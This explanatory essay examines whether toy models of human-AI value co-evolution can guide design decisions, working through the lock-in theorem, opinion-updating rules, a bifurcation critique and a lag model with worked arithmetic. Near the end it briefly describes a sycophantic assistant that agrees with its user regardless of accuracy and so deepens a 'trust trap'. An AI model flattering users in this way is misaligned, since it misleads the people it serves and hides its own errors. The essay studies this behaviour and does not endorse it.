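# Whether toy models of human-AI value co-evolution can inform alignment decisions

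## The feedback loop, the simple models of it and their three uses

In human-AI value co-evolution, human values and an AI system's values, or its model of human values, affect each other over time. Developers train AI systems on what people write and prefer, and people then consult those systems about what to believe, buy and do. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, study this process partly with toy models, which are deliberately simple, strongly idealised models that isolate a few factors rather than reproduce a real system. Some consist of two equations and contain no data. Whether such a model can help a developer decide what to build depends on what it is used for, and the same equations can be used for very different purposes.

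### The loop

A company trains a language model on human writing and on people's ratings of its answers. Some people who use the model come away with slightly different opinions. Those opinions influence the new text they write and how they rate new answers, and the company trains the next version on the result. This loop can shift a population's opinions without anyone intending it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, compare the process to an echo chamber and suspect that it ends in value lock-in, in which a set of values or beliefs is dominant and hard to change, even when evidence or circumstances change.

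The loop also has a smaller, faster version with only one person in it. Suppose a user, Ana, tells an assistant with a memory that she cares more about convenience than privacy. The assistant then recommends apps and summarises the news to suit that preference. A year later her circumstances have changed in ways that might have made her more careful, but the assistant has used its old record of her preferences to select much of what she has seen since, so she has changed less than she otherwise would have. Her choices are then added to the record as fresh evidence that it was right. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model to each user only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a smaller one for each person.

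Experiments provide fairly good evidence that AI influences people's views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. It also cites a study in which short dialogues with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. But such studies measure influence in only one direction. Qiu and colleagues complain, with some justification, that earlier work mostly left out the return path, in which people's changed views become training data.

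The feedback loop matters mainly if preferences can change, rather than being fixed facts about a person that a developer only has to measure better. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews several decades of research suggesting that they can. After a choice, people often come to value the option they took more highly and the one they rejected less. They judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor gives the survival rate than when the doctor gives the equivalent death rate. If the way of asking changes the answer, an assistant that talks to someone every day helps form the preferences it is supposed to learn.

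### The decisions that turn on it

At least four choices about an AI system depend on how the loop behaves:

1. How quickly a personal assistant refreshes its picture of the user.
2. How strongly it holds to the user's past values.
3. Whether the developer trains on data from users whom the system has already influenced.
4. How much the developer's written principles weigh against the values of the individual user.

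The refresh speed, λ, is the fraction of the gap between the assistant's record of a person's values and her current values that closes at each step. If Ana's preference for privacy over convenience is now 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the record has it at 4, then λ = 0.1 moves the record to 4.1 and λ = 0.5 moves it to 4.5. When λ is low, the record goes out of date, but when it is high, the assistant may mistake the effects of a bad week for a lasting change in her values. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that rapid adjustment could set off oscillations.

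It is harder to say how strongly an assistant holds to the user's past values, because no product has a single setting for this. Tomašev and colleagues use α in their model for the strength of the AI's pull on the user, which combines how closely the assistant's behaviour follows its record of the user with how compelling the user finds the assistant. A developer controls the first but only partly the second. Advice to lower α could therefore mean giving old conversations less influence on new answers or making the assistant less persuasive, which are different engineering projects with different trade-offs.

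Qiu and colleagues raise the question about training data. Developers fine-tune language models on human preference data and tend to treat it as an independent source of truth. But if a thousand people rate an answer highly because last year's version of the model convinced them of it, their ratings partly reflect that model's influence, and it is a mistake to count them as a thousand new pieces of evidence. How to correct for this is less clear, because excluding everyone who has used the system would soon leave a small and unusual group of raters.

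Developers also train models to follow written principles of their own, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec. Tomašev and colleagues add such principles to their model as a fixed point that attracts the assistant's record of every user. If the record moves towards the principles and the user at the same speed, it settles halfway between them. If its speed towards the user triples, the principles' share drops from a half to a quarter. A team that speeds up the refresh therefore also weakens the principles' influence, whether or not it means to.

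### What a model of the loop contains

A model of the loop has state variables, which are the quantities that change as it runs. These usually include the user's values, V, and the assistant's record of them, M. Many questions also need a third variable, E, for the values that the model counts as fitting present circumstances. Lag is the distance between V and E, so it can't be measured without E. E is the most contestable part of the model because someone has to decide that the world is moving in a direction people ought to follow, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model does not separate healthy change from harmful change.

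The updating rule is the equation or instruction for how a simulated person changes a belief or value after being influenced. Parameters are the numbers that stay fixed during a run, such as α, λ and the speed w at which the user learns from the world. A model with more than one person also needs a network, which is a list of who influences whom.

One step with Ana shows how the parts fit. She stands at 5, the assistant's record has her at 4, and present circumstances favour 9. Tomašev and colleagues use α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05 as their defaults. Leaving out her friends and any random wobble:

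- pull of the assistant: 0.1 × (4 − 5) = −0.1
- lesson of the world: 0.05 × (9 − 5) = +0.2
- Ana's new position: 5 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 5.1
- the assistant's new record: 4 + 0.1 × (5 − 4) = 4.1

Without the assistant she would have reached 5.2, so its pull cancelled half of what she learned. The rest of the model just repeats this step.

A modeller can run those repetitions in two ways. An agent-based model is a simulation that follows many individuals, each applying an updating rule, and reads off what the population does. The one by Tomašev and colleagues has 1,000 pairs of user and assistant, places each pair's values on 60 separate scales, connects each user to between 1 and 20 others, and by default runs for 10,000 steps. The alternative is a system of differential equations, which describes change as continuous and usually follows one pair or a population average. For a single pair theirs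 reads:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Equations this simple can be solved on paper, and the solution holds for every positive value of the parameters. A simulation run shows what happened for one choice of numbers and one sequence of random events, so learning what usually happens takes a great many runs. But solving equations on paper usually requires simplifying them. To make their equations solvable, Tomašev and colleagues replaced randomly wandering circumstances with a steady drift at speed v and dropped the users' random exploration. Simulations can easily include noise, irregular networks and people who differ from one another. A careful modeller uses both methods and checks that they agree where both apply.

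Either way the result is still a toy. Each of Ana's values is one number, whereas Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and lasting values, which can all conflict in the same person at the same time. In the standard version of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, everybody has an assistant and responds to it with the same α. A missing feature counts against a model only if the model's intended use requires that feature.

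### Four rules for how people change their minds

The updating rule builds a claim about human psychology into the model, often without much argument. The worked step used linear pull, in which a person moves a fixed fraction of the distance towards an influence. The main alternatives come from research on how opinions spread through social networks, much of it decades older than AI assistants. The rules can be compared using an example without the assistant, in which Ana is at 5 and hears from a friend at 6 and a colleague at 10.

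Under DeGroot averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person takes a weighted average of the views around them. Let Ana give half the weight to her own view and a quarter to each of the others:

0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5

This is linear pull with several influences at once. If everyone updates this way and the network is connected, the whole population converges on a single value, which real populations don't do. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, opens with a question the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked in 1997: if people grow more alike when they interact, why do any differences survive?

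Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave one answer in 1990, which was stubbornness. Each person keeps a partial anchor, of strength s, to the opinion they started with. With s = 0.4 and a starting opinion of 5, Ana moves to:

0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.9

The population now settles into lasting disagreement. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an assistant with a memory works much like this anchor, except that the Friedkin-Johnsen anchor is fixed, while the assistant's record changes as the user does, with a lag.

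Bounded confidence gives a different answer to Axelrod. A person is influenced only by views within a set distance of their own. If Ana's limit is 3, her friend counts and her colleague, 5 points away, does not, so she averages her own view with her friend's:

(5 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5.5

Populations that follow this rule can break up into separate clusters, each in agreement with itself and deaf to the others.

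Under repulsion a person moves away from the view they are shown. In its simplest form this is linear pull with the sign reversed. If Ana reacts against her colleague by a tenth of the distance between them, she goes to:

5 − 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 4.5

So with the same people around her on the same day, Ana ends up at 6.5, 5.9, 5.5 or 4.5, depending on the rule. The first three rules move her up by different amounts, but repulsion moves her down. Changing the weights in an averaging rule could not move her down when everyone around her is higher than she is.

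This matters for design. *Polarization on Social Media* uses an agent-based model to compare rules in which people move towards the opinions they see with rules in which they move away from them, and finds that the two give competing predictions about whether personalisation increases or decreases polarisation. Shielding people from opposing opinions keeps the camps apart if those opinions attract, but removes what was driving them apart if those opinions repel. To estimate which rule people follow, the study also ran an online experiment with participants recruited through Facebook. The answer might well differ between people, or between topics for the same person.

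### Three uses and what each has to show

An existence proof uses a model to show that stated assumptions are enough to produce an outcome. It is best suited to refuting the belief that the outcome can't happen, because one counterexample is enough. In the formal model of Qiu and colleagues, for instance, every user keeps gathering honest evidence, yet the group becomes certain of something false once trust between people and AI is high enough. This refutes the idea that a population will never lock on to a false belief so long as its members keep gathering honest evidence. The modeller doesn't need data, but does need a correct derivation, or code without bugs, and assumptions that people who thought the outcome impossible would accept. An existence proof doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

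A mechanism illustration uses a model to show how an outcome comes about and which ingredient drives it. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, attribute slow adaptation to an assistant that learns from its user's past. One run is not enough to establish this. The modeller has to show that removing the ingredient eliminates the outcome and that changing the parts that supposedly don't matter does not. In models of the loop, those changes should include the updating rule, because otherwise the supposed mechanism may turn out to be a property of linear pull.

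A quantitative forecast uses a model to predict how large a real-world effect will be or when it will occur. This use is much harder to justify. The parameters need measured values, and the modeller has to state the conditions under which the model applies. Above all, the model needs a record of predicting, with useful accuracy, data that the modeller had not seen. Matching a held-back part of a known dataset is weaker evidence than it looks, because a modeller whose first attempt fails can adjust the model and try again. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim to have met this standard. They say that simulations can inform studies of real adoption but cannot replace them.

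Researchers in social simulation, who build agent-based models of societies, use a list of seven purposes for models. The three uses fit into that list as follows.

| Purpose | What the model has to do | Corresponding use |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipate unseen data reliably and accurately enough to be useful | Quantitative forecast |
| Explanation | Reproduce observed outcomes by way of plausible mechanisms | None, until someone matches a mechanism illustration to data |
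| Description | Record what matters about a particular observed case | None; a toy model has no particular case |
| Theoretical exploration | Establish how a set of mechanisms behaves in general | Mechanism illustration; existence proof by theorem |
| Illustration | Make an idea clear with a concrete example | Existence proof by a single run |
| Analogy | Offer an informal way of thinking about something else | None; an analogy is not evidence |
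| Social learning | Help a group to a shared understanding | None, though a design team may gain from it |

Mechanism illustration is easy to confuse with "illustration" in the longer list, which is a modest purpose that one clear example can satisfy. A mechanism illustration needs the systematic testing that goes with theoretical exploration. Social learning is more useful than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. A product team that builds a small model together may discover that two members hold opposite views about how users react to advice, which is worth knowing even if the model is wrong about the users.

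The list comes with the rule that a model justified for one purpose needs a separate justification for any other. The best-known example of readers breaking this rule is probably *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome. Its computer model illustrated how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could end in collapse. The report stated that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers took them as predictions, and critics then attacked the model for forecasting badly.

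In models of the loop, the slide from illustration to prediction is harder to spot, because the advice drawn from them often has no numbers and so seems to need only a good illustration of the mechanism. Tomašev and colleagues present lightweight models as a way to find which design choices matter and in which direction they push. "Weaken the assistant's hold on the user's past" is advice about direction only, but it still rests on a modest prediction, because a developer who acts on it assumes that an effect nobody has yet observed will have the same direction in actual users. That assumption may be wrong. If Ana is back at 5, with the assistant's record at 4 and circumstances favouring 9, but she reacts against being told what she used to think, the assistant's influence is +0.1 instead of −0.1. She then moves to 5.3, further than the 5.2 she would have reached alone, so weakening the assistant's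 hold on the past would slow her adaptation.

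## Using a model to show that an outcome is possible

One of the clearest existence proofs concerns how words get their meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1936 that words could not acquire meaning by convention unless some convention was already in place. Brian Skyrms later built models in which meaningful signals emerge from simple learning or evolution, without any prior convention. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, use this example to show how little such a model has to establish. Skyrms needed only one case to refute the claim of impossibility, so he didn't have to show that human language began this way or that his result holds under different assumptions.

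A proof that an outcome is possible doesn't show how likely the outcome is or whether its conditions hold outside the model. The proof's value also depends on the claim it refutes. A model showing that AI influence could go badly refutes no one's view, because nobody denies this. The lock-in theorem of Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner addresses a claim more worth refuting.

### The lock-in theorem, step by step

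Qiu and colleagues use a model to show that a group that shares an AI adviser can fall into lasting error despite honest evidence. Honest evidence protects one person working alone, however. If she measures something repeatedly, with independent errors that average out to zero, the mean of her measurements converges on the truth.

In the model, one adviser and N − 1 users all want to know the same number, μ, such as the percentage of phone apps that pass on location data. At every step, each of them takes a private measurement equal to μ plus a random error with variance σ².

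The model tracks how sure everyone is by means of precision, which is one divided by the variance. If a single measurement counts as precision 1, the mean of t measurements has precision t. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule for combining two estimates: weight each by its precision, and add the precisions. Suppose Ana has an estimate of 5 with precision 4 and hears an estimate of 10 with precision 1. She moves to

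(4 × 5 + 1 × 10) ÷ 5 = 6

and her new precision is 5. The rule is right only if the two estimates rest on separate evidence.

Each participant has two beliefs. The private estimate is the mean of their own measurements. The aggregate belief combines this estimate with what the participant has heard from others, and it is the only belief others can see.

People usually discount what they hear, so the model multiplies the stated precision of a source by a trust factor. With trust of 0.12, a belief that arrives with precision 100 counts as precision 12. The adviser's trust in each user is τ1, which represents how strongly the developer trains the system on people's preferences. Each user's trust in the adviser is τ2. A trust matrix lists who trusts whom and by how much, and with three users it looks like this:

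| | Adviser | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's trust in | 0 | τ1 | τ1 | τ1 |
| User 1's trust in | τ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2's trust in | τ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3's trust in | τ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros among the users mean that they never talk to each other. At each step everyone adds up precisions again:

adviser's new precision = private precision + (N − 1) × τ1 × a user's last precision

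user's new precision = private precision + τ2 × adviser's last precision

Now follow a piece of evidence around. The users' beliefs reach the adviser, which multiplies their combined weight by (N − 1)τ1. One step later the adviser's belief reaches the users, who multiply its weight by τ2. A full circuit takes two steps and multiplies the weight of the group's old evidence by (N − 1)τ1τ2. If that product is above 1, the old evidence gains weight on every circuit, and if it is below 1, the old evidence fades. The threshold is therefore

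(N − 1)τ1τ2 = 1

With a total of 101 people and systems, N − 1 is 100, and both trusts need only exceed 0.1. The table shows what happens above and below this threshold. "Weight after 50 steps" is the weight of the evidence circulating since the first step, relative to its initial weight.

| Both trusts | Product | Multiplier per step | Weight after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 | about 0.005 |
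| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.2 | about 9,100 |

A circuit takes two steps, so the multiplier per step is the square root of the product. This multiplier is the spectral radius of the trust matrix, the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix eventually scales a list of numbers. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in occurs for any pattern of trust when the spectral radius exceeds 1, with the single adviser as a special case. They also ran 15 simulations each for products of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9 the group's beliefs approached the truth, at 1.0 they approached it with too much confidence, and at 1.1 they settled on a wrong value in every run.

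The cause is double counting. Ana tells the adviser what she believes, and the adviser updates its own belief to reflect hers. When she consults it, she treats its view as a separate source even though it already includes hers, so she becomes more confident. She then reports this stronger belief, and the adviser learns from that too. A hundred other users are doing the same. Each user's belief comes back with only 0.0144 (0.12 × 0.12) of its original weight, but these small effects add up across a hundred users.

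New measurements keep arriving, and they are unbiased, but they come too late to correct the group's error. Each measurement's weight is amplified in the same way at every step, so one from the eleventh step, with ten fewer steps of growth, always counts for less than one from the first. With both trusts at 0.12, the first ten rounds of measurement end up with about 84% of the total weight, however long the group continues, so any bad luck in those rounds stays in the result. Someone averaging her own measurements over a thousand rounds would give the first ten only 1%.

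Below the threshold, all old measurements end up with about the same weight, so their errors average out. The errors would also average out at any level of trust if users passed on only their own measurements instead of their aggregate beliefs. The adviser's precision would then grow in proportion to the evidence, because users would not be repeating back what it had told them.

### How wrong, and under what conditions

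"False" in the theorem means "not exactly μ". Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has zero chance of arriving at exactly the right value, but a locked-in group can still end up close to it. Under their equations, with 101 participants and both trusts at 0.12, the typical final error is about 4% of the typical error of a single measurement. A person working alone would need roughly 650 measurements to be as accurate.

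The users are overconfident. After 50 steps, each user's stated margin of error is about fifteen times too small, and the discrepancy keeps growing. If they had all pooled their measurements without double counting, they would have reached the same accuracy by about the seventh round and kept improving. Instead, the group in effect stopped learning in its first week, while its confidence kept rising. If μ later changed, as the share of apps that pass on location data surely would, the new measurements would have almost no weight against the old.

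The error is also this small only because the users' errors in the model are independent, so they mostly cancel across a hundred users. If in each round all the users instead made the same mistake, perhaps because they had read the same misleading article, the typical final error would rise to about 28% of a single measurement's error, and a lone user would need only 13 measurements to match the group. The theorem holds in both cases, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a developer.

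The other condition concerns trust. Qiu and colleagues call (N − 1)τ1τ2 > 1 a relatively weak requirement, and it is weak if trust stays fixed as the population grows, since with a million users a trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough. But they note in a footnote that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, so a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Suppose the adviser has a fixed total amount of trust to divide among its users, say 5. Then τ1 is 5 ÷ (N − 1), the N − 1 cancels, and with τ2 at 0.12 the product is 0.6 for a hundred users or for five million. Whether a larger population is closer to lock-in therefore depends on how trust changes with size, and the theorem takes trust as given.

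Average trust can also be a misleading guide to whether lock-in occurs. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to users with different levels of trust, where lock-in depends on the sum of τ1 × τ2 over all users. If twenty users have both trusts at 0.3 and eighty have both at 0.05, average trust is exactly 0.1, which would be the threshold for a uniform group. But the sum is 20 × 0.09 + 80 × 0.0025 = 2.0, twice what lock-in requires, and the twenty more trusting users contribute nine tenths of it. The other eighty still become locked in, because they listen to an adviser that has learned mostly from those twenty.

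The extended theorem also covers trust that drifts slowly while the sum stays above 1. It doesn't cover users who stop listening when they notice that the adviser keeps contradicting their measurements. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI capabilities that don't come from human data might counteract the loop, but they leave open how strongly.

Two further assumptions matter when the question is about values. The first is that there is a true μ, which is natural for a question about apps but much less so for one about how much privacy is worth. The second is that people add up precisions. If they averaged opinions instead, with weights that sum to one, nothing in the loop could grow by a fifth at every step.

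### Checking that the headline follows from the equations

The lock-in theorem is wrong as printed, but only because of a slip. It refers to the private estimate, which is the mean of a person's own measurements and so converges on μ no matter what anyone trusts. The proof in the appendix instead defines the error as the distance between μ and the aggregate belief. The theorem holds when stated for the aggregate belief, and the arithmetic about the first ten rounds also shows why.

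*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a more serious case. It models three quantities: human cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q, and the capability of AI models, written here as C because M already means the assistant's record. The adjustable parameter u is the degree to which people hand their thinking over to AI, from 0 to 1. The paper's main result is that people and models improve together when u is below a critical threshold, while above it the system degenerates towards low diversity.

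They describe the threshold as a transcritical bifurcation. A fixed point is a state in which nothing changes, and it is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. In a transcritical bifurcation, two fixed points meet as a parameter changes and exchange stability, so a small push now sends the system away from the state it used to return to.

The simple proportional relations that Wu and colleagues use in their simulations give the following equations, with k replacing their α because α has another meaning here.

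dH/dt = a(1 − u) − b·u·H + r₁

dQ/dt = c·H − d·k·u·C + r₂

dC/dt = e·Q − f·β·k·u·C + r₃

All the lower-case constants and β are positive, except that the r terms, which represent outside help such as education, data curation and technical innovation, may be zero. Wu and colleagues solve for H and Q at the fixed point and leave the capability to be "determined by the remaining equation". Their paper does not include the rest of the calculation, but it takes only a few lines. Setting each rate of change to zero gives

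H* = (a(1 − u) + r₁) ÷ (b·u)

C* = (c·H* + r₂) ÷ (d·k·u)

Q* = (f·β·k·u·C* − r₃) ÷ e

For every u above zero each line has exactly one answer, so there is exactly one fixed point. To see whether it is stable, push the system slightly away. A disturbance in H shrinks at the rate b·u and depends on nothing else. For Q and C, the standard test uses the matrix of how each one's rate of change responds to the other and to itself:

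| | Response to Q | Response to C |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of Q | 0 | −d·k·u |
| Rate of change of C | e | −f·β·k·u |

A pair of equations of this kind returns to its fixed point if the trace, the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries, is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the trace is −f·β·k·u and the determinant is e·d·k·u. The first is negative and the second positive at every positive level of reliance u, so the single fixed point is stable and the claimed bifurcation does not occur.

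Numbers make this easier to see. With every constant set to 1 and no outside help, the system comes to rest here:

| Reliance u | Human capacity H* | Data quality Q* | AI capability C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The long-run level of human capacity, H, falls smoothly as u rises, and H grows without limit only at u = 0. At u = 0.1, H moves towards 9 whether a population starts at 1 or at 20. The rise from 1 looks like enhancement, while the fall from 20 looks like decline.

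In their figure of the resting levels, Wu and colleagues place the threshold at the point where the gradient of Q* changes most. Any curve that isn't a straight line has such a point. In these equations, Q* is a constant divided by u, plus another constant, so its gradient changes fastest at the lowest u plotted. Starting the plot at 0.05 instead of 0.1 would move the "threshold" from 0.1 to 0.05. A simulation that stops before it has settled would put the threshold somewhere else, but its location would then depend on the stopping time.

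None of this shows that a threshold is impossible. The equations have only one fixed point because they are linear in H, Q and C, and there are reasonable ways to make them otherwise. Suppose that people build new skills out of the skills they already have, so that growth is proportional to H and levels off:

dH/dt = H × (a(1 − u) − b·u − H)

With a and b at 1, the fixed points are H = 0 and H = 1 − 2u. They meet and exchange stability at u = 0.5, which is a real transcritical bifurcation. A floor at zero could also produce a threshold. Wu and colleagues define their three quantities as non-negative, but the printed equations don't enforce this. With r₃ at 1 and everything else as in the table, the resting level of data quality reaches zero at u = 0.5, and a floor would hold it there for all higher values of u. Each threshold depends on an added assumption, which anyone using it would have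 to state and defend.

The difference matters for decisions because a threshold suggests that reliance is safe up to some point, which decision-makers then need to find and stay below. In the equations as printed, every increase in reliance does some harm, and the first increases do the most. Wu and colleagues say that their model is conceptual and not quantitatively validated, which is a fair defence against the criticism that it is unrealistic, but not against the criticism that their conclusion doesn't follow from the model itself.

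### When a possibility in a model says something about the world

Even if the derivation is sound, philosophers of science disagree about whether we learn anything about real people from it. A how-possibly explanation describes how an outcome could come about, as opposed to how it did. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, argues that models can supply evidence for such explanations. Priori (2025), in *Simulare per spiegare*, makes a similar case for agent-based models in economics, arguing that they reconstruct plausible mechanisms by which an outcome could arise.

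Defenders of very simple models usually argue that if we were sure something couldn't happen, a credible model in which it happens should make us less sure. A contributor to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* applies this to policy, arguing that an intuitively convincing claim may be false and that an idealised model can provide the counterexample before anyone builds a policy on that claim.

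Two papers take the opposing view. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, in *Erkenntnis*, objects that leading defenders never explain which features of a minimal model are supposed to let us learn from it. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) concludes that we can learn nothing about a real target from such a model without adding information or presuppositions about that target.

Both sides have a point about the lock-in theorem. A developer might argue that users cannot lock in to an error because they check facts for themselves. The theorem shows, without any data about real users, that this conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. But the conclusion might still be true. To get from the theorem to "our users could lock in", the developer needs to know whether users treat the system as an independent source and whether the trusts multiply to more than 1, which is the kind of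 information the critics demand.

Confirming those assumptions would still not show that the model explains the outcome. Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that a toy model may accurately represent both the cause and the effect and still offer only a possible explanation of the effect. Even if users do double count and their opinions do become more alike, the opinions might have converged because everyone was following the same election.

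Being unable to rule out an outcome is not enough to show that it is possible. In *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (2023), Verreault-Julien points out a paradox: if a how-possibly explanation is valuable merely because nobody can rule it out, then ignorance creates value, since the less we know, the less we can rule out. A developer who has never measured trust can't rule out lock-in, but this lack of data isn't evidence that lock-in could happen.

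Researchers who study how scientists share information have faced a version of this problem. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, which became known as the Zollman effect. In his model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she believes is better and sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network, but results from the old drug give no information about the new one.

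If every doctor sees every result, one run of bad luck can lead the whole community to drop the better drug, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, misleading results spread slowly and somebody usually keeps testing the better drug, so the community takes longer to agree but is right more often. Philosophers took this as a reason to think that real science might benefit from less communication, or from some stubbornness.

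Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with at least 10,000 trials at each setting and found the effect only in a small range of settings. Zollman had set the better drug's success rate at 50.1%, against 50% for the other drug. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better drug succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5% and above. The advantage was also smaller in larger communities. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected community.

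The effect thus appears only when the problem is hard, with nearly equal drugs, few doctors and small batches of data. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this model, so Zollman's existence proof still holds. But others used his result for what they call "how-potentially" modelling, in which a model is used to identify something that might well occur in real communities and deserves investigation. The need for a hard problem weakens that use, because robustness matters for it, though not for Skyrms's purpose. If nobody knows which settings resemble a real community, an effect that appears in most settings is more likely to occur in a real community than one that appears in few.

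The preprint and the published paper differ on how far this should lower confidence. In the preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) wrote that only robust results should be used to generate advice, and called reduced communication a robustly poor recommendation. In the published version, they acknowledge another model and two experiments with some evidence of a similar effect, and conclude that confidence in the effect's importance should fall "to some degree". The milder conclusion seems right, because conditions that occupy a narrow range in a model can still be common in the world, and plenty of research does involve small samples and small differences.

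By this standard the lock-in theorem is in a better position than the Zollman effect was in 2007. It gives the boundary as a formula, so developers at least know what to measure to find out which side their system is on. Choosing a remedy raises the same difficulty in both cases. Rosenstock and colleagues note that hiding data from people is an odd response to a shortage of good data. Doctors who keep testing both drugs, or who demand more evidence before they abandon one, avoid the early mistake and still learn from everybody. With an AI adviser, getting users to trust it less would bring the product in the formula below 1, but users would also make less use of what other people had correctly measured. Separating what users found out for themselves from what the adviser told them would remove the double counting without that loss, if a developer could find a way to do it.

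## Using a model to illustrate a mechanism

Tomašev and colleagues built their model to illustrate how an assistant that learns from a user's past can slow that user's adaptation. The model also includes friends, random exploration, local communities and a changing world, so it takes some work to find out which part slows adaptation.

### Why the user falls behind

Three things change at each step of the simulation for every pair of user and assistant:

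new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + friends + exploration

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new E = E + drift

As before, V is the user's values, M the assistant's record of them and E the values that fit present circumstances. Of the simulation's 60 scales, 40 are common to everybody and 20 concern only the user's community, so E differs between groups. The friends term moves V 5% of the way towards the average of the user's friends. Exploration adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.001 on each scale. Drift is a step of length 0.002 in a random direction, and some runs add sudden jumps.

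In the model, a user whose values fit E perfectly scores 1, and the score falls as their values get further from E. Users also delegate tasks to the assistant, which acts on M, its record of the user, so the total score for a user and their assistant depends partly on how well M fits E.

The size of the lag is easiest to see without friends and exploration, and with E moving at a constant speed v in one direction. After a while the user and the record also move at speed v, each some distance behind what it follows. The record closes a fraction λ of its distance from the user at each step, so it can only keep pace with her from v/λ behind. With v = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, that distance is 0.02. The assistant therefore pulls her backwards by αv/λ at every step, and what she learns from the world has to cancel this pull and still carry her forward by v:

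w × lag = v + αv/λ

lag = v(α + λ) ÷ (λw)

With w = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Pull of the assistant, α | Backward pull per step | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.24 |

The model's scales run from −1 to 1, so these lags would be 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 on Ana's scale from 0 to 10. In the simulations with constant drift, users' scores also fall as α rises.

The user gets no warning of this. In the model, she uses the assistant less if its record stops matching her values, but the record stays 0.02 behind her whatever α is. At the default settings, she therefore uses it 99.8% of the time, even if it has multiplied her lag by six. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant, one that agrees with its user regardless of accuracy, makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even this small mismatch.

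### Shocks, principles and institutions

The same equations describe what happens when circumstances change suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 0.8 and counted the steps until the population's average score was back to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, which means a strong pull towards a record that updates slowly. The equations for a single pair show the same pattern. This table gives the number of steps in which the slowest-closing part of the lag shrinks by 63%:

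| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 75 | 46 | 24 |
| α = 0.5 | 238 | 128 | 41 |

A strong assistant with a fast refresh (41 steps) does slightly better than a weak one with the default refresh (46 steps). The times also change smoothly. At α = 0.25 and λ = 0.1 the time is 77 steps, with no jump on either side, so a designer shouldn't treat α = 0.25 as a safety limit.

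In a more extreme run, E jumped by 1.5 at step 30 and the simulation stopped at step 150. Tomašev and colleagues describe the population with α = 0.5 as trapped in a persistent state of poor fit, while the one with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. By their equations for a single pair, the lag at the end of that run is about 0.55 for α = 0.5 and 0.09 for α = 0.1. But they also prove that the system always returns to equilibrium, and after 500 steps the larger lag would fall to 0.03. The population is "trapped" only in the sense that it recovers slowly compared with the length of the run. Whether that counts as value lock-in depends on how long a step is in real life, which the model doesn't specify.

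Principles written by the developer can make even communities that never meet more alike. Suppose circumstances favour +1 for one group of users and −1 for another, while the principles are set at 0 and influence the record as strongly as the user does. With the default α and w and no contact between the groups, their members settle at +0.5 and −0.5. If members instead have friends in the other group, at the default strength, and there are no principles, they settle at +0.33 and −0.33. With both influences, they settle at +0.25 and −0.25.

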